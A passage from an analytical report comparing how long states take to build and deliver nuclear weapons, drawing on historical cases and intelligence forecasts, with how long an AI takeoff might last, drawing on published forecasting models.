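One of Reed and Stillman's reasons for optimism was that nuclear secrets do not stay secret. In the 1960s, managers at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory in California, had tested a version of this idea, asking whether a country with limited resources could design a credible weapon without access to classified information. They called the test the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be next to build a weapon.

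The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that gets government records released, has published heavily censored copies of the project's papers. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. They could use only published sources, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that the supervisors' facial expressions could not reveal whether they were on the right track.

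The managers expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their design at the end of 1966, and the experiment ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. According to a State Department summary, three physicists working part-time produced a workable design in about three years. A veteran weapons designer told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

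Nobody built the device, so the experiment shows only that capable outsiders could design one on paper. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The laboratory had chosen these three carefully, they ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and they could use its computers. Frank thought that much of the skill needed to make a real weapon comes from practice and is hard to pass on in documents.

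Even so, the experiment is good evidence that design knowledge was not the main barrier. The final report assumed that the imaginary country would have the factories it needed, and named the production of fissile material as its major expense. The plants to produce it would have needed several hundred employees.

A country starting without fissile material could complete this kind of design work while it built its plants, so the design would add little or nothing to the total time. For a country that already had the material, design and engineering might become the slowest stage. The experiment's three years would then overestimate the time needed, because a government in a hurry could assign hundreds of experienced people instead of two or three beginners working part-time.

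### Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland

Of the states without nuclear weapons, Japan is one of the closest to having what it would need to build one. It has several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, under international inspection. Outside observers often say it could build a weapon in six months to a year, but an internal Japanese government study after North Korea's 2006 test reportedly estimated three to five years. Sagan explains that the officials were considering what would deter North Korea, so they included the time to expand Japan's nuclear plants and build a prototype warhead small enough for a missile.

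The shorter estimate may be right for a single crude device. But a Japanese government that felt threatened would want a weapon it could use, so its own officials' figure is probably the better guide. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that a security official in the prime minister's office had said Japan should have nuclear weapons, but that this could not happen quickly.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea said at Harvard University in April 2023 that his country had the technology to arm itself with nuclear weapons within a year, but that the decision involved complicated political and economic questions. His estimate is hard to justify unless South Korea has prepared in secret, because it has many power reactors but no commercial plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Wohlstetter's team estimated four years for countries in this position, including South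 Korea. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civil purposes. Such plants would take years to build but, once running, would greatly reduce the time needed for a weapon.

In Europe, the debate since early 2025 has mostly been about whether France and Britain could protect their neighbours, and few participants have said how long it would take a country to build its own bomb. Prime Minister Donald Tusk of Poland said in March 2025 that his country would be safer with its own nuclear arsenal, but that getting one would take a very long time. He was surely right, since Poland has a research reactor but no nuclear power station.

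Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told a Polish newspaper in 2025 that Germany could build a nuclear weapon within months, though he stressed that this was hypothetical. Germany has shut down its power reactors but still has an enrichment plant that makes fuel for other countries. Grossi's estimate is much shorter than any of the engineering estimates for a country that has to produce its own fissile material. He may have meant only the technical work, without allowing for politics or delays.

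These estimates generally start after the decision to build a weapon and leave out how other countries would respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before it leaves, so a government that obeyed the treaty and waited would lengthen a one-year programme by a quarter. Sanctions or pressure from an ally could delay the programme far longer or end it, as happened in South Korea in the 1970s.

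### How well intelligence services have forecast the bomb

American forecasts of a Soviet bomb varied widely at the end of the Second World War. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that the intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected it to take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. Groves thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore, but it soon got enough from deposits in occupied Germany.

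The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what happened. American intelligence made all of them except the last, which is by Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of the Israeli parliament.

| Country and date of forecast | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, September 1949 | First bomb most probably in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 | Nearly four years too late |
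| China, December 1960 | First test most probably in 1963, perhaps 1962 or 1964 | First test in October 1964 | About a year too early, but within the range |
| China, August 1964 | First test after the end of 1964 | First test in October 1964 | A few months too late |
| India, April 1966 | Could test within a year of a decision | Test about two years after the 1972 order | About a year too early |
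| Iraq, October 2002 | Probably a weapon before 2010 if left alone | Iraq had no active programme | Far too early |
| Iran, 1992 | Able to produce a weapon in three to five years | No known weapon by late 2026 | Far too early |

The CIA issued its 1949 forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test. Other American officials were already studying radioactive dust from the explosion, but the agency's forecasters had apparently not heard about it.

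The August 1964 forecast for China was wrong because analysts underestimated the country's supply of fissile material. Satellite photographs correctly indicated that the test site would be ready within about two months. But the analysts had misjudged which of China's plants was producing the material, so they thought the country did not have enough for a bomb. They gave this estimate more weight than the evidence from the test site and predicted a later date.

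Intelligence estimates of how long India would need to go from a decision to a test fell steadily between 1963 and 1972. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, traces these estimates through declassified documents. In 1963, American analysts thought that India needed about two years to free itself from foreign controls and another two or three to produce a device. British analysts estimated twelve to eighteen months in 1965. American analysts estimated less than a year in 1966 and "a few days to a year" in August 1972.

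*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* repeats a similar retrospective estimate, that after China's 1964 test India was six to eighteen months from having the capability. But India's first project ended without an explosion, and its second still took about two years. All of these estimates except the 1963 one therefore look too short, though nobody can be sure how fast India would have gone if its leaders had hurried.

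American intelligence gave no warning of the Indian test in May 1974. British analysts had promised their ministers six months' warning of most kinds of test, but had also said that India could secretly prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. Five months before the test, they wrote that India was well placed to carry one out. They judged India's capability well but didn't know that it had already decided to test.

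India surprised the United States again with its tests in May 1998. The party that had just won the Indian election had promised in its manifesto to make India a nuclear weapon state. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that American analysts had assumed Indian politicians would weigh the drawbacks of testing as American politicians would. India had also learned when American satellites passed overhead and hid its preparations from them. The analysts had failed to predict a test rather than a build time, since India had been able to explode a device for 24 years.

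American analysts first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. According to Sagan, inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991 found a programme much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. If Hymans is right that Iraq was still far from success, the error was smaller, but the agencies had clearly missed a large secret effort. In 2002, American analysts were determined not to miss another one, and they wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its programme.

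People have predicted for more than three decades that Iran would have a bomb within a few years. Netanyahu made such a prediction in 1992, and in 1995 American and Israeli officials said Iran was about five years away. In 2005 American intelligence reportedly put it at about ten years. By around 2012 Israeli intelligence had moved its own earliest date to 2015 or 2016, and all of these dates have passed.

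But some of the forecasts were about what Iran could do rather than what it would do. In 2007 American intelligence said that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. If, just before the 2015 agreement, Iran needed two or three months to produce that much, the forecast was about right, even though Iran did not build a bomb.

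### Why some forecasts ran early and others late

Researchers disagree about whether underestimates or overestimates of nuclear progress are more common. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who spent several years in government archives, wrote on the political science website Good Authority that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He found that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and he treats the 2003 Iraq error as a major exception.

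Alexander Montgomery, the sceptic about foreign nuclear assistance, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Geoff Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery examined American analyses of sixteen countries and found overestimates for nine, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Bollfrass and Montgomery may disagree partly because they count different things. Bollfrass scores many individual estimates, and a routine finding that a country has not yet decided to build a bomb can count as a success. Montgomery judges the estimates for each country as a whole, so a single long-running mistake about Iran counts as much as an accurate record on another country.

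Montgomery and Sagan warn in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that disputed dates also make estimates harder to score. An analyst who said in 1978 that Pakistan needed six years would have been exactly right by the 1984 date its scientists claim, but fourteen years too early by the date of its first test, in 1998.

Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb have been much too high. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of the 1970s, eight countries had tested or built a nuclear device. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to build a bomb. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by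 independent experts.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, thinks experts expect nuclear weapons to spread partly because the word "proliferation" comes from biology, where cells multiply by themselves. Experts remember the countries that surprised them by getting a bomb but forget the larger number that surprised them by giving up. When inspectors failed to find nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, many experts first suggested that Saddam Hussein had moved or buried them. Analysts also remained suspicious of South Africa for years after it announced that it had dismantled its arsenal.

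His explanation accounts well for the inflated forecasts of how many countries would have the bomb, but it can't explain why American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came or missed Iraq's plants before 1991. Both governments had already decided to build a bomb and were hiding the work, and outsiders tended to assume that plants they couldn't see didn't exist.

Montgomery thinks that American policy often distorts the estimates. He pointed out that warnings about a secret North Korean enrichment programme grew stronger after 2000, just as American policy towards the country hardened. In 2010 he thought the evidence for the programme was weak, but a few months later North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. North Korea is therefore a poor example of exaggeration, and the 2002 estimates about Iraq fit his explanation better. The plant doesn't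 prove, however, that the earlier warnings about North Korea had the timing right.

Rivalry between countries can also lead analysts to expect a bomb too soon. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that intelligence services usually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. Days after China's first test in October 1964, American analysts thought it more likely than not that India would decide to develop weapons within a few years, and that the country could have about a dozen by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades.

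American agencies began to assess the spread of nuclear weapons systematically only in the late 1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2005). *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of other countries' nuclear intentions. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate to highly accurate over the period, which Miller attributes to learning from the early failures. Because they were about whether a country wanted a bomb, they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of how long it would take to build one.

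Intelligence services would find it difficult to assess the nuclear programme of an industrial country with nuclear power stations. Bollfrass found that they made more mistakes about large and complex programmes, especially those that produced electricity, but did better where international inspections were strict. Inspectors would make it harder for such a country to hide a weapons project among its civil plants. If it expelled them, other governments would no longer be able to follow its progress, but would have a strong reason to suspect that it was building a bomb.

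## From a first explosion to a weapon that can be delivered

A successful test proves that a state can produce a nuclear explosion, but it uses up the device. To threaten anyone, the state needs several more devices, aircraft or missiles to carry them to a target, and a chain of command that settles who may order their use. Its opponent also has to believe that this would all work. Hymans usually stops counting at the first test but notes that the work continues after it. F in the formula for the window is the time this further work takes.

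The political scientist Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, divides the work into two parts. Weaponisation turns a test device into a compact, reliable weapon that fits an aircraft or missile. To become operational, the armed forces must then acquire the training and procedures to use it. By Kampani's count, the five recognised nuclear powers took up to two years to weaponise, while South Africa took eight, Pakistan ten and India fifteen. Becoming operational took the recognised powers another five months on average, and the later states nearly four years.

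Kampani's figures for how long the five older nuclear powers took to weaponise look too low. He says the later states took nearly twenty-eight times as long on average, which implies an average of less than five months for the older five. But France had no bomb in service until July 1964, more than four years after its first test.

### The delay in six countries

The British dates in the table come from the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the French ones from IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, and the Indian ones from Kampani. The other three rows are less exact. China's dates are those of live tests of a bomb dropped from an aircraft and a warhead carried by a missile, which may have come before any unit was ready for war. Pakistan's row starts from the date its scientists claim for a first device and adds Kampani's ten years. North Korea's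 missile dates come from two American intelligence assessments, and in the earlier one analysts expected the weapons to be unreliable.

| State | First test or device | Delivery by aircraft | Delivery by missile | Delay to aircraft | Delay to missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | October 1952 | 1956 | 1962 from a bomber, 1968 from a submarine | about 4 years | about 10 or 16 years |
| France | February 1960 | October 1964 | 1971 | 4 years 8 months | about 11 years |
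| China | October 1964 | May 1965 | October 1966 | 7 months | 2 years |
| India | May 1974 | about 1995 | 1996–97, reliability uncertain | about 21 years | 22 to 23 years |
| Pakistan | about 1984 | about 1994 | 2003 | about 10 years | about 19 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | none known | 2013 to 2017 | none known | 7 to 11 years |

According to NTI's *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview*, Britain's first model of nuclear bomb entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1953, but the V-bombers, the jets meant to carry it, only began to enter service in 1956. France ordered the prototype of its bomber, the Mirage IV, in April 1957, nearly three years before its first nuclear test, but had none on alert until October 1964. Most industrial countries already own capable strike aircraft, so they might save much of this time.

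China was by far the fastest of the six, partly because it had been developing missiles alongside the bomb. But its first nuclear missile could reach Japan but not Moscow or the United States. China had no missile that could reach the American mainland until about 1981, about seventeen years after its first test. A state's delay therefore depends on which opponent it wants to deter, and the AI leader may be far away.

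### Three weeks in the United States, two decades in India

The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima twenty-one days after its first test, and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb was an untested design. The air force had set up a special bomber group in December 1944, seven months before the test, and its crews had practised with dummy bombs. By August 1945 Japan could barely defend its airspace and could not strike back at American cities, so the United States did not need a large arsenal or one that could survive an attack. Another country could also train bomber crews before its first test, but few countries that want a deterrent face an opponent as weak as Japan was then.

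India exploded a device in 1974 but could not reliably deliver a weapon until about 1995. Its prime minister did not formally authorise weaponisation until the spring of 1989, according to Kampani's later book, *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*. After that, India took about six years to get a weapon it could deliver by air, and about ten to make its forces operational. Six years is a better guide to how long the work takes than the 21 years from the first explosion, although some of the work, such as trials with another aircraft, had begun in the early 1980s.

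Six years is still slow for a country that already had a working device and modern French aircraft. Kampani blames secrecy, which a few scientists and officials maintained because Indian leaders feared American economic sanctions. The scientists developed the bomb without considering the aircraft, and it turned out too long for an ordinary pilot to take off with safely. Until 1994 they worked with one modified aircraft and one test pilot, according to the extracts in Strategic Study India's *When, exactly, did India get a nuclear weapon?* (2014).

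The chain of command was even weaker. When India secretly prepared for all-out war with Pakistan in 1999, only four people at air force headquarters knew about the programme. The air force had never learned what types of weapon existed, how many there were, what it was supposed to do with them or who held the arming codes. At least three prime ministers in the 1990s seemed so uninterested that officials briefed their principal secretaries instead.

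Kampani's evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews, which other scholars can't check. South Asian Voices' *Article Review* makes this objection and adds that India was poor, worked under sanctions after 1974 and had no known foreign help with its weapons. In his *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2014), Kampani answers that India's weapons scientists never lacked money and that the country had found ways around American export controls. The air force had already rewritten the computer code of an earlier aircraft, which took about five years, so he thinks it could have helped with the bomber if anyone had asked. His answer is persuasive about the aircraft, but it doesn't rule out poverty as a cause of delay elsewhere. A state that hid its programme from inspectors today would have the same reasons to hide it from its own pilots.

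### The case that a few weapons, or doubt, are enough

Some strategists hold that a state doesn't need a large or reliable nuclear force to deter an attack. An attacker can't be sure that the defender's bombs would fail, so it has to weigh the possible loss of one city against whatever it hopes to gain. On this view, called existential deterrence, even an undeclared arsenal can protect a state. The French general Pierre Gallois argued that the smallest margin of doubt in the opponent's mind is enough.

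Outsiders often believed a state had a usable arsenal before it did. By the late 1980s many foreign observers thought of India as a nuclear power. *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)*, a private chronology from Johnston's Archive, lists Indian nuclear alerts in 1984 and 1987. If Kampani is right, India had no deliverable weapon in either year. If deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, India may have had some protection years before its air force could deliver a nuclear weapon.

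Israel has relied on ambiguity for longer than any other state. Egypt and Syria attacked it in October 1973, about six years after it probably acquired nuclear weapons, and Iraq fired around forty missiles at it in 1991. The chronology records an Israeli nuclear alert in each war, though historians dispute the one in 1973. Ambiguity did not prevent either attack, but its defenders argue that it may have limited them, since Egypt and Syria fought mainly over land that Israel had occupied in 1967, and Iraq used conventional warheads although it had chemical weapons.

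But this restraint has other possible explanations. The Egyptian army had good reason to stay close to the missiles that protected it from Israeli aircraft, and the United States had warned Iraq against using chemical weapons. At most, the two wars suggest that an unacknowledged arsenal can discourage an enemy from trying to destroy the state, and they don't support the idea that it prevents war.

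Pakistan's early crises are better evidence for existential deterrence. In 1990, during a confrontation over Kashmir, Pakistan's foreign minister made what Indian leaders took to be a veiled nuclear threat. India did not attack. Pakistan had not tested a weapon and, by Kampani's count, could not yet deliver one reliably. But India had no ready arsenal either, and its scientists had not shown their prototype to the air force. Pakistan was therefore at least partly bluffing, against an opponent that could not respond with nuclear weapons. American diplomats were also trying to calm the crisis, and India may never have meant to attack.

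China's small arsenal may have helped deter a Soviet attack in 1969, when Soviet leaders considered bombing China's nuclear plants after border fighting but decided against it. They had reason to fear that one or two Chinese weapons might survive, but also that an attack could lead to a long land war against a very large army.

### The case for a force that can survive an attack

If an attacker can destroy all of a state's weapons before launch, having them may make an attack more tempting. Most strategists therefore think a deterrent must include weapons that could survive a first strike and still reach their targets. Gallois agreed that weapons must survive, so he disagreed with these strategists less than his talk of doubt suggests. Whether AI could find and destroy a small force is a separate question, but small forces had trouble surviving even without AI.

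Pelopidas and Philippe's *Unfit for purpose* argues that France had no credible deterrent of this kind until 1974 at the earliest, ten years after its first bomber went on alert. In 1959 the French air force estimated that it would need at least 316 bombers just to get through Soviet air defences. It eventually had 36 in front-line squadrons, with 40 bombs. The paper also calculates that a Mirage IV bomber, after refuelling in flight, still had about 1,350 miles to go to Moscow and enough fuel for 860 at most.

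Other governments noticed these weaknesses. In 1972 British intelligence thought that a surprise Soviet attack would probably destroy all eighteen French land-based missiles and that the bombers had very poor prospects. When President Pompidou visited a Soviet missile command in 1970, Leonid Brezhnev invited him to turn a launch key and told him, "You have just destroyed France." The third French missile submarine entered service in 1974, allowing France to keep one at sea. Pelopidas and Philippe think even this may not have guaranteed that France could retaliate.

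The early French force may still have deterred someone. The Soviet Union didn't attack France in those years, but an attack would have risked war with the United States whatever weapons France had. De Gaulle told a minister in 1963 that the French force was a "starter" that would pull the Americans in. The French case therefore shows how long France took to build a force that experts respected, but not whether France needed one.

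The British government also doubted that vulnerable weapons were enough. It cancelled a land-based missile in 1960, mainly because an enemy could have destroyed it in its silo, and later moved its deterrent to submarines. These decisions are evidence of what a well-informed government believed, although governments also buy weapons for prestige.

In *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013), Narang tests the question across countries by comparing how smaller nuclear powers have planned to use their weapons. A state with a catalytic posture uses its arsenal to draw in a powerful protector, one with assured retaliation promises nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack, and one with asymmetric escalation threatens to use nuclear weapons first if invaded. He finds that small arsenals deter little. Only asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, while states with assured retaliation still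 suffered intense conventional fighting.

Narang (2010) points out in *Posturing for Peace?* that Pakistan can be compared before and after 1998, when it moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation while India kept to assured retaliation. In 1999, India fought Pakistani troops who had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, but its own forces did not cross it. India massed its army on the border in 2001 and 2002 and again did not invade. But it hadn't invaded in 1990 either, so Pakistan's change of posture probably doesn't explain all of India's restraint.

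Shaw, who reviewed Narang's 2014 book for the Arms Control Association, wrote that the book demolishes the assumption that merely possessing a nuclear weapon deters. The evidence covers too few countries to support such a strong claim, especially as scholars disagree about how to classify them. Narang classifies France as a case of asymmetric escalation, but Pelopidas and Philippe say that its actual forces fitted a catalytic posture. Moving France from one group to the other could change the result noticeably.

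Even with a secure nuclear force, a threatened government might deter an invasion but still face blockades, sabotage or economic pressure. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds that when two states move from nuclear instability to stability, the chance of a militarised dispute between them rises by 950 percent. Such disputes include threats and minor clashes as well as wars. The likely reason is that states feel freer to fight on a small scale when neither expects the other to risk a nuclear war.

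A catalytic posture would do little against the protector itself. De Gaulle did say that the French force was also aimed at "abusive protectors", but France never had to test whether it could deter one.

### How many years this stage adds

If doubt about whether the state can deliver a weapon is enough to deter an opponent, this stage adds no time. Protection could begin with the first weapon, or earlier if the opponent believed that one already existed. If the state needs a few bombs that an aircraft can deliver, the delay has historically ranged from three weeks in the United States to nearly five years in France and about ten in Pakistan, which worked in secret. An industrial state with modern aircraft could reasonably plan on one to five years if it involved its air force from the start.

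Britain took about sixteen years after its first nuclear test to deploy a force that could survive an attack, and France took at least fourteen. Both had American protection in the meantime, and neither hurried as a state facing an AI takeoff might. Britain deployed its force only about six years after the United States agreed in 1962 to sell it Polaris submarine missiles, but a state arming itself against the United States could not expect that help.

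A state could save time by building missiles and submarines while it was still working on the bomb. South Korea, for instance, test-fired a conventional ballistic missile from a submarine in 2021. South Korea would still need a warhead small enough for the missile and enough submarines to keep one at sea at all times. For a state without a head start, building a survivable force would add roughly six to sixteen years to the build time.

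## Models and scenarios of how long an AI takeoff would last

Whether a threatened state would have that many years depends on how long an AI takeoff lasts. Forecasters have tried to estimate this with models. Most of their estimates run from a few months to a few years, though some allow for decades, and all rely heavily on guesses.

### How AI could speed up its own improvement

AI gets better when developers use more computing power or write better software. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, training data and techniques for improving a system after training. New chips have to come from a factory, but a company can run better software on the chips it already owns. If AI could do all of a company's research, it might improve its own software faster and faster without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

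Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) weighs the same two forces as Bostrom's equation, the research effort and the difficulty of further improvement. The difficulty grows because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The balance depends on a number usually written r:

r = doublings of software capability / doublings of total research effort

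If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the capability. Because the improved AI also does the research, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, capability keeps doubling at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Progress could still be very fast for a while if r is below 1. The pace would jump when far more numerous and faster AI systems replaced human researchers, then decline from that higher level because the feedback loop was weak.

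### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden quantify this loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. The company gets no more computing power, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The outcome then depends on three main parameters.

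| Parameter | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates | 11 years |

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the methods Davidson and Houlden tried suggested that software progress would be 10 to 28 times faster. They chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

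Their estimate of r starts from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. Then they cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines on which to discover new methods. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation.

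The result is only just above the threshold of 1, and each of these adjustments changed it by more than that margin. Without the first adjustment, for example, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. The range in the table is wide because of this uncertainty, so the data provide little evidence about whether the loop would accelerate.

The room for improvement is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI would take about ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then list ways software could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as using better data or exchanging information directly between copies, and guess how much each would add.

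The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. By their estimate software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up reduces the first doubling time to about eleven days. After that:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress, and its middle value is 0.3. Each doubling takes about 12 percent less time than the last if r is 2.5, and about 3 percent less if r is 1.2. The value of r falls as software approaches its limits, so every run eventually slows down.

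Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, AI made more than three years of progress, measured at recent rates, within one year. In about 40 percent, it did so within four months. In about 20 percent, it made more than ten years of progress within one year. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, an early language model that mostly produced incoherent text, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect another three years' worth of progress, starting from AI that already matches top researchers, to produce systems well beyond human ability in many fields.

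The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Under their assumed distribution, the initial speed-up exceeds six about 60 percent of the time. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of twenty, which is exceeded about 17 percent of the time. A model in which the initial speed-up stayed constant would therefore have given almost the same two results. The match is partly a coincidence, since some runs accelerate and others slow down. Acceleration matters more for the four-month result.

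Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". It represents AI ability as a single quantity and assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility of a radical new method or a sudden stall. Holding computing power constant probably makes the estimate too slow, while ignoring human delays probably makes it too fast. When they tested a version in which AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 32 percent, though they had also chosen more generous values for r and for the room for improvement.

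### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, covers a longer stretch of the process. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with today's systems and follows them through several milestones:

- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
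- A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between it and them is twice the gap between them and the median professional.

The forecasters give most weight to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI writes code very quickly, a company has more ideas to test than its chips can handle. Further gains in coding then help less and less, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

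With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a loop driven only by improvements in research taste slows down, with each doubling of research speed taking about 20 percent longer than the last. The loop accelerates in 38 percent of simulations. In the slower cases, AI can still reach superintelligence because the model also includes growth in computing power.

Lifland's version gave a 26 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent for his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. His forecast leaves a 40 percent chance that the transition takes at least three years or never finishes.

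Lifland's forecast covers more AI progress than Davidson and Houlden's, so its longer duration does not necessarily mean slower progress. In his forecast, an automated coder still has to become a good researcher, and superintelligence may require more than three years' worth of progress. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will start. He expected disputes about how to model a takeoff to matter more over the following year than new data would.

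### AI 2027 and the moving start date

The group is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises the timetable. In the scenario, AI agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence roughly six to nine months later, by early 2028.

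A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 can't be likely as a whole. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Davidson and Houlden's model implies only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind AI 2027. The group's own later model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least that fast.

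Since then the group has repeatedly revised its estimate of the start date. In December 2025 it forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than it had with the model used for AI 2027. Most of the change came from correcting the old model, which had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. New evidence about AI accounted for less of it.

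The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and on 10 November 2026 it published *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone acted to slow progress.

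These changes concern when a takeoff starts, which does not determine how long it lasts. But the two are related in the December model, because some inputs affect both. Among simulations in which AI takes over coding in 2027, 35 percent have a feedback loop stronger than the one assumed for AI 2027, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. An early takeoff would then tend to be short, which is the worst combination for a state that has not yet started a weapons programme. Kokotajlo doubts this link and thinks a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

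Thomas Kwa of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the start date was very sensitive to one of the model's 33 parameters. This parameter describes whether doubling the length of the coding tasks AI can complete gets easier or harder as AI improves. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026), Kwa reports that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By Hymans's count, nine of the ten successful nuclear weapons projects took less time than that 21-year difference.

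Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters. Its median date for AI to do 99 percent of AI research work is 2032, even though he deliberately chose several assumptions that slow progress. He concludes that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it. His model forecasts progress only up to full automation and does not estimate the time from there to superintelligence.

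### The case for a slower takeoff

Sceptics point out that an AI company with a vast automated workforce would still have a limited number of chips on which to test its ideas, and that the most informative experiments may be nearly as large as the training of a leading system. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, a takeoff would soon have to wait for more chips.

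There is some evidence that a shortage of chips would slow research less than this. AI researchers surveyed by the AI 2027 team expected to make progress about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But people who have never worked under such a shortage may misjudge its effect, and an automated workforce could leave each researcher with far less than a tenth.

Any work that AI can't do would also hold back the rest. Kwa's model uses a standard rule, Amdahl's law, for this:

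maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the work automated)

If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes at most ten times faster. If AI does 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times. A few tasks that people still have to do, such as judging whether an unfamiliar system is safe to use, could therefore keep progress much slower than the AI's own speed would allow.

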